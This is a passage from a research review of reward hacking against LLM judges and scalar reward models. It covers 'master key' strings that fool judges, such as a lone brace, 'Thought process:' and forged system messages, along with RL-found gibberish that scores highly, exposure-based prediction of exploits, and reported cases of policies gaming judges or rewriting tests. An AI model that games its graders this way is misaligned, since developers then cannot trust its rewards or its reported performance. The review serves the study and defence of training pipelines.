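| Llama-3-70B | off-the-shelf | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | off-the-shelf | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | off-the-shelf | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | off-the-shelf | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | trained | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | off-the-shelf | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | off-the-shelf | 12.4% | 57.7% |
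| General-Verifier | trained | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | off-the-shelf | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | trained | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | trained, with repair | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | trained, with repair | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% is thus the average for one judge, and some individual rates are higher. Averages also hide large differences between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the strings on Multi-subject RLVR and 25.6% on MATH, where it accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

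A filter that blocked only the ten known strings would achieve little, because similar strings also work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short entries for ones close in meaning to three of the master keys, and tested six of the matches on GPT-4o. The string "Let's do this step by step." fooled it on half of the GSM8K questions.

Susceptibility to master keys varied unevenly with judge size. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest master keys, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models tend to solve the problem themselves and, when their own solution matches the reference answer, accept the policy's answer without properly checking it.

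They tested this idea by removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the two answers to compare. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. A judge can't solve a question that isn't in its prompt, so something other than solving the question must cause most of the errors on NaturalReasoning.

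The same idea may explain a puzzling result about step-by-step reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. The table shows average false-positive rates without and with this procedure, for test sets ordered by difficulty.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
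| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

When they reason, all four judges accept empty answers most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. This is consistent with a judge solving the problem itself, finding that its solution agrees with the reference, and crediting the policy with that solution. On AIME the judge often fails to reach the reference answer, so it finds no match. Reasoning therefore isn't a dependable defence for a judge that has the answer key, and on easy problems it can make the judge accept many more empty answers.

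### Repairing a judge by fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to train a judge on examples of empty answers. They started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. For 20,000 of its questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence, and labeled it incorrect. Such a sentence typically restates the task without solving any of it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples and named the resulting models Master-RM. Although "RM" stands for reward model, both are judges that answer yes or no. None of the ten master keys was in the training data, so the low rates in the table show that the training generalized to new strings.

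The repaired judge, Master-RM-7B, still accepted correct answers. It agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On VerifyBench, which tests whether judges correctly match answers to references, it scored 94.5%, compared with 89.1% for the model it was based on.

The 20,000 empty answers explain only part of Master-RM-7B's robustness. Multi-sub RM has the same base model and was trained on the same 160,000 examples, without the empty answers. Its average false-positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model, which used a different grading prompt. Ordinary training on graded answers had apparently removed most of the flaw already. The empty answers helped most in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Surprisingly, Multi-sub RM did not pick up the weakness from Qwen2.5-72B,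 which labeled the 160,000 examples and itself accepts two thirds of the master keys. Training a model to grade does not always remove the flaw, however, since General-Verifier is also a trained judge and accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems.

### Strings from the judge's own predictions

Testing ten hand-picked strings can't show how many others would fool a judge. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used the judge's own language model to generate candidates. Li, Wu and Liu prompted it with a question and a cue for a solution, collected the most likely continuations of one to seven tokens, and tested which ones changed the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". Because a language model produced these strings with fairly high probability, a policy might plausibly write them too, whereas gradient searches tend to produce strings that no policy would sample.

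Li and colleagues tested six off-the-shelf judges on four sets of questions, again giving the judges the correct answer. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the judge accepted at least one of the discovered strings on more than 90% of the questions. "Okay," on its own fooled Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the set. Master-RM accepted at least one of the strings found with other models on only 2% to 10% of questions.

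Filtering the input would protect some judges much better than others. Omni-Judge, a trained judge built on Llama 3, accepted at least one string discovered on other model families on 30.4% of questions. Excluding strings with special symbols, role markers or words that announce a verdict cut this to 1.4%, so a filter would stop most of them. For Qwen3-30B, the same exclusion lowered the rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because it also accepted ordinary words.

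Fine-tuning on discovered strings lowered Qwen3-30B's rate to 0.4% on strings from other model families. The first attempt with Omni-Judge failed. Its rate rose slightly, to 32.3%, because 44% of the available training strings were fragments of a forged chat format, and other kinds were too rare for the judge to learn from. When Li and colleagues sorted the strings into nine kinds and weighted each kind equally, the rate fell to 10.0%. The variety of the training strings mattered more than their strength or number. Training on ten strings spread across the kinds left a rate of 4.0%, while training on the ten that had fooled the judge most often left 98.2%. Fifty strings, most of them from two kinds, left 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, but the gaps are large enough to show that a repair that looks complete on familiar attacks can still fail on new ones.

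The repair of Qwen3-30B also worked during training. When a small policy trained on MATH problems, the original judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers in five of ten runs, while the repaired judge never accepted that many in a run.

### Gibberish with a high reward

A scalar reward model has no grading instructions and writes no verdict, so attackers can't exploit it with forged instructions. They look instead for answers that it scores wrongly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find such answers. They rewarded it for answers that the target reward model scored high and a second reward model scored low, since such disagreement suggests that an answer lies outside the target's training data. The answers remained readable because the attacking model wrote ordinary text.

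Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed that limit. Their attacking model starts out writing normal language, but a fixed substitution table replaces each token with another before the reward model sees the answer, so a sensible reply becomes a jumble of word fragments, code and scripts from several languages. The reward model scores the jumble, and GRPO trains the attacking model on that score, with no KL penalty. The attack requires neither the reward model's weights nor a second reward model.

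The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained the attack on 10,000 real user prompts and evaluated it on 100 others, with eight answers to each. For comparison, GPT-5 answered the same 100 prompts. The two attacks in the table use different substitution tables and attacking models.

| Answers | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
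|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attack, with another model's token numbering | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Attack, with a random substitution table | +43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's answer, a string of repeated programming terms and foreign words, scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story. A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, gave similar results, with 97.9% and 92.9% of attacking answers scoring above GPT-5's.

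High-scoring gibberish is rare, and it took reinforcement learning to find it. The reward model scored random tokens well below real answers, and did the same with the attack's output before training, which averaged −18.15 with the random table. Cutting high-scoring gibberish short can also lower its score sharply, though it makes no difference to the quality for a human reader. In the attack that used another model's token numbering, the full 2,048 tokens of an answer scored above +30, but the first 1,792 scored about +7 on average.

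### How the two weaknesses differ

A judge receives its instructions and the policy's answer in one stream of text, with only formatting to separate them. An answer can therefore be written to look like part of the instructions, as the null models' answers were. This attack doesn't work on a scalar reward model, which has no instructions to override. If Zheng and colleagues are right about the Llama judges, a judge that follows instructions better may even be more vulnerable to forged ones.

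A scalar reward model is vulnerable because it is trained on pairs of readable answers. This training does little to determine how it scores gibberish, yet it must score any input. Developers can instruct an off-the-shelf judge to reject anything that isn't an answer, but when Zhao and colleagues' prompt told judges to say no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, several still accepted a solution consisting only of a colon.

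The form of the output also affects how easy an attack is. A scalar score has no fixed ceiling and responds to small changes, so an attacker who sees only the scores can tell when a change has slightly improved a low-scoring string. Zhang and colleagues' attack used this feedback to raise a score from −18 to +44. A judge that outputs only yes or no doesn't reveal such small improvements, unless developers average its votes or weight its grades by their probabilities.

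The two weaknesses overlap. Li and colleagues took strings that fooled a 3-billion-parameter yes-or-no judge and tried them on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. With the strings, an average of 80.9% of scores were 4 or higher, compared with 37.7% for bad answers without them. The test was small and covered only one reward model. An off-the-shelf judge used by Ackermann and colleagues gave high scores to strings of brackets and invented tags, so nonsense can fool judges too.

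For training, an exploit's distance from the policy's normal writing probably matters more than its score. A policy may well write "Thought process:" in its first few steps. The gibberish needed a substitution table that no ordinary policy has, and a policy that starts from fluent English would probably have to produce a lot of low-scoring nonsense before reaching it.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

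Each of these papers counts something different as a success, so comparing their success rates directly would not establish which kind of scorer is weaker.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues' phrases | the judge's scores | a higher average score out of 5 | 2.93 → 4.63 on dialogue |
| Zheng and colleagues' null model | the judge's output probabilities | the judge prefers it to GPT-4's answer | 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
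| Zhao and colleagues' ten strings | nothing | the judge accepts the string as correct | 6.0% to 80.6% on average, off-the-shelf judges |
| Li and colleagues' discovered strings | the judge's output probabilities | the judge accepts at least one of many strings | over 90% in 22 of 24 cases |
| Zhang and colleagues' gibberish | the reward model's scores | it scores above GPT-5's answer | 92.9% to 100% |

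Even within one paper, success rates can depend heavily on the attack conditions. Li and colleagues report rates of over 90% when a string replaces the whole answer. When they added the same strings to the end of a wrong solution, the average rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for Master-RM. The high rates also reflect the best of many tries. Against Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the attacker had 936 strings to choose from. Across all the judges, the median single string worked on 30.3% of questions.

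Reported rates can also differ between papers for the same strings and the same judge. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems. Li and colleagues tested the ten master keys on the same judge and dataset and reported a rate of zero. For Omni-Judge, Zhao and colleagues reported 49.4% for the worst string, while Li and colleagues reported 0.01% for all ten together. The difference probably comes from how they ran the judges. Zhao and colleagues gave each trained judge its own grading prompt, and General-Verifier's prompt includes an instruction to reason before stating a decision. Li and colleagues read the verdict from the first token the judge would write.

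Studies of judges and studies of reward models have also developed largely separately. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works and selected 45 for the first systematic review of judge security. They distinguish between attacks on judges, attacks that use judges as a tool, and the use of judges for defence or evaluation. Their search phrase, "LLM-as-a-Judge", would tend to miss attacks on scalar reward models.

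Existing shared tests of these attacks cover only judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and seven defences in one framework and found that many attacks, including empty answers and fake reasoning, succeeded consistently across tasks and models. A fair comparison with reward models would need to run the same search for attacks against both kinds of scorer, with the same budget and definition of success.

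## Which weakness a policy finds during training

A flaw in the judge becomes an exploit only if the policy produces the triggering answer often enough for the reward to reinforce it. If a judge marks a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of mathematics problems, for example, a policy that never answers with a brace will not learn to exploit that flaw.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether developers can predict, before training starts, which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. Their prediction combined one measurement of the judge with one of the policy. It was correct in all 12 main runs in which an exploit occurred, and in nine of ten follow-up runs. However, the test favoured the prediction because they had taught the policy the bad habits beforehand.

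### Exposure

The judge's half of the measurement is its false-positive rate on a pattern, such as an answer consisting only of a brace. The policy's half is its propensity, the share of its answers that consist mainly of that pattern before training begins. Multiplying them gives the pattern's exposure, which is easiest to read as a number of rewarded exploits per training step:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

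In these experiments the policy wrote 256 answers per step. If 4% of them are lone braces and the judge accepts 63% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 rewarded braces per step. If the policy writes a lone brace only 0.3% of the time, the exposure drops to about 0.5. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every brace would reward fewer than one per step.

### Teaching a policy bad habits

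Lyu and colleagues tested 14 families of patterns. Thirteen come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of automatic checkers for mathematics, and the last is the reasoning opener "Thought process:". The families include stray symbols, random characters, text made to look like a system message, and bare claims that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues chose one string to represent each family, except for gibberish, where they generated new random characters each time. They submitted each string as the answer to 471 problems, gave the judges the correct answers for reference, and counted how often each judge accepted the string.

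The study used seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, four off-the-shelf and three trained. It measured the accuracy of six, and all six graded ordinary answers well, with balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely writes such strings. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers to the candidate problems fell into any of the 14 families, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given a total exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the strings. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these doses rotated across three starting policies so that every family had each dose once. Because the doses did not depend on the judges' false-positive rates, the researchers could separate the effect of propensity from that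 of the false-positive rate.

This kind of contamination can also happen by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated by rewriting the tests. They kept every solution that passed its tests, a common way to filter such data, so the cheating solutions stayed in and made up about 1.2% of the total. Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the six that did not, but when it was fine-tuned first, it ended up cheating on 96% of problems. The reward came from running code, so this result is evidence about how policies pick up habits rather than about judges.

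Lyu and colleagues then trained 36 policies. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four core judges, three starting policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more tested three held-out judges on the hard problems, and three used a policy with no planted strings. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row.

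### What exposure predicted

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table's second column shows how often each measure, taken before training, picked out the pattern the policy exploited first. For the 24 core runs, the third column gives each measure's AUROC, which is the probability that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one (0.5 is chance).

| Measure taken before training | First exploit identified | AUROC |
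|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. Judges with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be the ones that were exploited, but four judges are too few to generalize from.

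Exposure's AUROC is only 0.037 higher than the false-positive rate's, and the gap shrinks to 0.017 on the held-out judges. A developer who only wants to know which flaws are dangerous therefore loses little by testing the judge alone. Exposure helps more in predicting which dangerous flaw the policy will reach first. Its advantage may also depend on the experiment's design. The planted doses differed by a factor of about 13, but natural propensities could easily differ by a factor of thousands, and the policy's habits would then matter more.

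Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. A pattern was typically rewarded a few hundred times (234 to 804) before the policy began to exploit it, so a pattern rewarded twice as often is exploited in about half the time. The fitted line predicts onset at roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. For the brace with an exposure of 6.5, that is around step 40. At an exposure of 0.5, it would be nearly 600 steps, twice the length of these runs. In practice, exploitation might never begin at that exposure, because the policy gradually stops writing planted strings that earn little reward.

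Because planted strings made up a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, a large share, Lyu and colleagues ran six further tests with only two patterns planted, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose pairs for which the measures gave different predictions. In one pair, the policy wrote a false claim of authority 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, while the policy wrote a bare assertion of correctness 0.6% of the time and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The second pattern had the higher false-positive rate, but the first had the higher exposure, 3.3 against 1.4, and the policy exploited the first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in all six runs, though exploitation came about a third earlier than the fitted line predicted.

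### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Every exploit in the main runs happened on the hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time. On the easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not develop into exploits. Lyu and colleagues had 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, and the policy exploited the judge only on the hard set in seven pairs and only on the easy set in none.

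The reason is that GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, the rewards have mean q and standard deviation s = √(8q(1 − q)/7), so the advantage of an accepted answer is

(1 − q)/s = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of answers to hard problems and around 64% of answers to easy ones. The formula gives 1.87 at q = 0.2 and 0.70 at q = 0.64, so an accepted brace is worth about 2.7 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

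Rejections widen the gap further. A rejected answer has an advantage of −q/s, so a pattern that the judge accepts with probability FPR has an average advantage of

FPR × (1 − q)/s − (1 − FPR) × q/s = (FPR − q)/s

For the brace, which has a false-positive rate of 0.63, this average is about +1.0 on hard problems and −0.02 on easy ones. The judge accepts 64% of all attempts on easy problems, so a string it accepts 63% of the time does no better than an ordinary attempt, and training doesn't push the policy to write it more often. Multiplying this average by the propensity gave a slightly better predictor than exposure, with an AUROC of 0.993, mainly because it doesn't raise false alarms on easy problems.

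Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because the hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, and nobody trained on sets drawn from a single source. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide some separate evidence that difficulty matters. In *SimHack*, they analysed 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the tests, and found that putting easy problems first tended to make hacking start sooner. They suggest that the hard problems are then concentrated late in training, where few honest solutions compete with the hacks. More answers per prompt could also speed up hacking, as one would expect if the number of rewarded exploits per step matters.

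Developers usually prefer problems that the policy can't yet solve reliably, since it learns little from ones it always gets right. A judge's mistakes also affect training most on the problems developers prefer.

### Patching one hole, and what comes after the first exploit

A developer who spots an exploit will probably write a rule against it. To test this kind of patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. All four policies still exploited the judge. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy switched to another one, so the rule delayed the exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

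Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the remaining run, exposure predicted fake system messages, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers, so by the formula above the messages had almost no advantage, and they never spread.

A policy can replace its first exploit with another later in training. In two of the runs with a pair of planted patterns, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted a lone brace 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time, but the policy wrote the brace about four times as often. In both runs the brace took over first, at step 40. "Thought process:" followed at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and had replaced the brace by step 300.

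The average advantage also explains why a policy can move from one exploit to another. Once nearly every answer is a brace, the judge accepts about 69% of each group, so another brace has an average advantage of about zero. An answer that the judge accepts 86% of the time still has a positive average advantage. In all six runs with a second exploit, the later exploit had the higher false-positive rate. The policy can only switch if it still writes the better string occasionally. In one run, it had stopped writing that string by the time the string would have had an advantage, and it stayed with the first exploit.

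The policy's habits largely determine which of the judge's flaws it exploits first, but the judge's false-positive rates have more influence on which ones it exploits later. For a long training run, a flaw that the policy rarely triggers at first is therefore still worth fixing if its false-positive rate is very high.

### Two newer judges

Most of the judges in the study were small models from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues also audited two models released in 2026, with step-by-step thinking turned off. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems, even though its prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and fake system messages on 0.6%, and almost never accepted the other strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings.

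With Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, a policy that answered with a brace 4% of the time would receive almost nine rewards per step. At 0.3% it would receive fewer than one, and Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that their run at that rate would show no exploitation. They didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because no pattern could have had an exposure above 0.17.

That is a large improvement between two models of the same family, and the smaller model did better. But the audit tried only one string from each family of strings, and a single string's false-positive rate can differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points. Both models were also given the correct answer, which makes it much easier to reject an answer with no content.

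### Biases in rubric judges

On open-ended tasks, a judge is more likely to overrate a style than to accept an empty string, and without an answer key it is hard to tell when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a known bias to the reward, in an environment they call CHERRL. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric, and a second copy adds 0.5 to the score if the answer shows a particular habit. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum, and the first score serves as the measure of real quality.

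The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations tested, which paired each of four habits with two tasks: following instructions and answering health questions.

| Task | Habit that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | friendly closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | a particular phrase | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | a particular word family | 116 | 1.09 |
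| Instructions | a rigid three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | praising its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | praising its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |

The bonus was the same size for every habit, so the differences in timing must come mostly from the policy and the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues split these differences into discoverability (how soon the policy finds the habit) and exploitability (how fast the habit spreads afterwards).

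They explain discoverability by the odds ratio in the last column, measured over the first 60 steps. This is the odds that a good answer shows the habit, divided by the odds that a poor one does. When the ratio is above 1, the habit tends to come with good answers, so training for quality makes it more common before the bonus has had much effect. When the ratio is well below 1, as with self-praise, training for quality works against the habit. In terms of exposure, the ratio indicates which way the propensity will drift.

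The pattern in the table rests on only six runs, and the paper's follow-up weakens it. Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated two of the combinations with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonuses, the phrase in health answers had a lower odds ratio than the three-part layout, yet the policy found it far sooner, at steps 133 and 70 compared with 316 and 262. The two habits belong to different tasks, so the odds ratio may still explain how soon a habit is found within one task, but it can't be the whole explanation. Rarity probably matters too. The paper suggests it as the reason the policy never exploited the other two combinations, friendly remarks in instruction following and the three-part layout in health answers.

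A weakness seems easier to exploit when the policy can easily produce the habit on request. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time, the friendly remarks 99% of the time and the self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part layout only 66% of the time. The layout was also the only habit that spread slowly. It took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whereas the phrase in health answers went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. With a larger bonus, the layout started spreading earlier but hardly any faster.

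Exploitation also made the policies worse at the task. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, the score before training was 42.8. It rose to 47.4 after training without a bonus but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Although self-praise appeared only at step 460, it did the most damage to the skill being trained on both tasks.

### Patterns that no audit lists

An exposure audit needs a list of patterns to measure, and Lyu and colleagues warn that larger policies may find patterns that are not on their list. Their evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. The 12 runs that showed exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent.

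Even small policies can find unlisted patterns. Wang's policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and no planted habits, and they exploited reference-free judges with fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In the one set of runs where the judge was smaller than the policy, Wang looked for exploits based on odd strings and saw none. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found the same kind of score inflation with a 12-billion-parameter policy, but only in three of five runs.

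A rough calculation shows why these runs didn't need any planting. Wang's smaller policy wrote 64 answers per step and at first got more than three quarters of them wrong. The best judge accepted about 16% of wrong answers, so it rewarded around eight mistakes in the first step. These rewards were spread over all the ways of getting a problem wrong. Training discourages wrong answers overall, because the judge accepts them less often than correct ones. The policy gains from mistakes only by moving towards the kinds that the judge accepts more often than the average answer, and no one has catalogued those. Wang tried to use measurements taken before training to forecast how deeply a policy would exploit three new judges, but the test was inconclusive.

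The largest policy in these studies, the Gemini model trained by Kenton and colleagues, learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. It also learned to declare problems flawed. Lyu's list includes planted verdicts, but the detectors for them ignore any response with a boxed answer or real mathematical work, so they would have missed the same trick attached to a full solution. The list doesn't include declaring a problem flawed.

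Even with a complete list, measurements of the starting policy can become inaccurate as training proceeds. In the programming runs that Deng and colleagues studied, hacking sometimes took much longer to become dominant in a policy that hacked more often before training, and repeated runs of the same recipe differed. They had more success with a simulation that uses a few small runs to estimate how each behaviour spreads from one problem to another. The simulation was fitted on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the median onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion to within about 11%. But it, too, needs a detector for the hack in question.

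The alternative is to look for new patterns during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs from their six exploited runs, without the quality scores or any hint of which habit earned the bonus. The agent compared answers from early and late in training, detected the exploitation in all six runs, and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that checked each sampled step separately missed three of the six. All of these habits leave visible traces, such as a stock phrase or a closing line of self-praise. Such an agent has much less to find when the only flaw is a wrong sum in an otherwise ordinary solution.

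## Reported cases of models gaming their judges

Lyu and colleagues planted bad habits in their policies, and Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bias in their reward. In most of the cases below, nobody planted either, and the policy found a weakness in the judge on its own. In the best-documented cases, the judge was a prompted general-purpose model. These cases show what gaming looks like, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because people write up failures more readily than uneventful runs.

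### Answers that look finished

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose by accident while Jinyan Su was comparing 16 GRPO training runs, which combined four base models with four mixes of rewards. One mix used only questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each draw on several documents. The judge, GPT-4o, was given the correct answer and a long grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Su also tested the trained models on SimpleQA's questions, which were not used in training, and GPT-4o graded those answers too.

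In the run that trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. On HotpotQA, it rose from about 30% to 95%. The other 15 runs, including the one that trained the larger Qwen3-8B on the same reward, showed no such jump.

Su then checked whether the responses contained the correct answer, or at least its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of responses, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the answer, and 85% of the accepted responses did not. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as the share of accepted responses that contained the answer, but its table contradicts this.) Before training, the judge accepted 5.3% of responses and 8.0% of all responses contained the answer, so the policy had learned no new facts. The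 post doesn't explain why the judge accepted 31.3% on this sample but about 95% on the training curve, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

Five more gradings of the same responses gave between 32% and 34%, which rules out noise. The layout had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's responses had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. To test whether layout alone could affect the grades, Su had other models reformat the responses without changing the answers, and graded them again.

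| Responses | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Hacking policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Hacking policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's judged accuracy by 7 to 15 points. The hacking policy gained nothing in three of its four tests, as one would expect if it already wrote in the style the judge overrates, but it gained 10 points in the fourth. A strong rewriter may also have added some correct content to the responses, which would exaggerate the effect of formatting.

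Su switched to a five-line grading prompt that limits the judge to checking whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This is only weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because 15 of the 16 runs with the old prompt did not have the problem either.

This judge and the one in Zhao and colleagues' run, which collapsed into stock openers, were both given the correct answer. Judges on open-ended tasks usually have only a rubric, and rubrics mostly reward an answer for including particular content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analysed went to criteria of this kind, such as mentioning a topic or including a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize something unwanted or require the judge to check that a claim is true. During training, policies satisfied far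 more of the first kind, while their performance on the second stayed flat or got worse.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to differences in how hard the criteria are to meet. A rubric score is a weighted sum, so a criterion adds the same number of points however hard it is to meet. In medical questions, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add as many points as a reminder to drink water. The reminder takes no clinical reasoning, so a policy can include it in nearly every answer. This argument concerns only what the reward favours, and doesn't prove that training will produce this behaviour.

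Small judges may reward length. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained policies to imitate people in conversation, using Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The policies wrote implausibly long replies, repeated recent turns word for word, and sometimes put several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these behaviors but introduced others, much as Lyu's policies switched to another pattern when a rule blocked the first.

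### Fluent answers that are wrong

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained a model on its own judgments. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and graded them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, and repeated the cycle once. So that the model would make mistakes, Zhou switched off its reasoning and required a terse format, which held its accuracy to about 21%. Zhou checked the answers against a key that the judge never saw.

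Across three runs, the share of test answers that the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it passed, rose from 65% to 91%.

The same model wrote and graded the answers, so the grader might have become more lenient. Zhou checked this by grading with the original, frozen model, whose false-positive rate rose almost as much, from 0.65 to 0.89. The newly accepted answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by three points, and the judge's overrating barely changed. Judges that had no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it, with the share rising from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B,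 and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B.

The size of the headline gap depends on how weak the policy was. A judge's pass rate is

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

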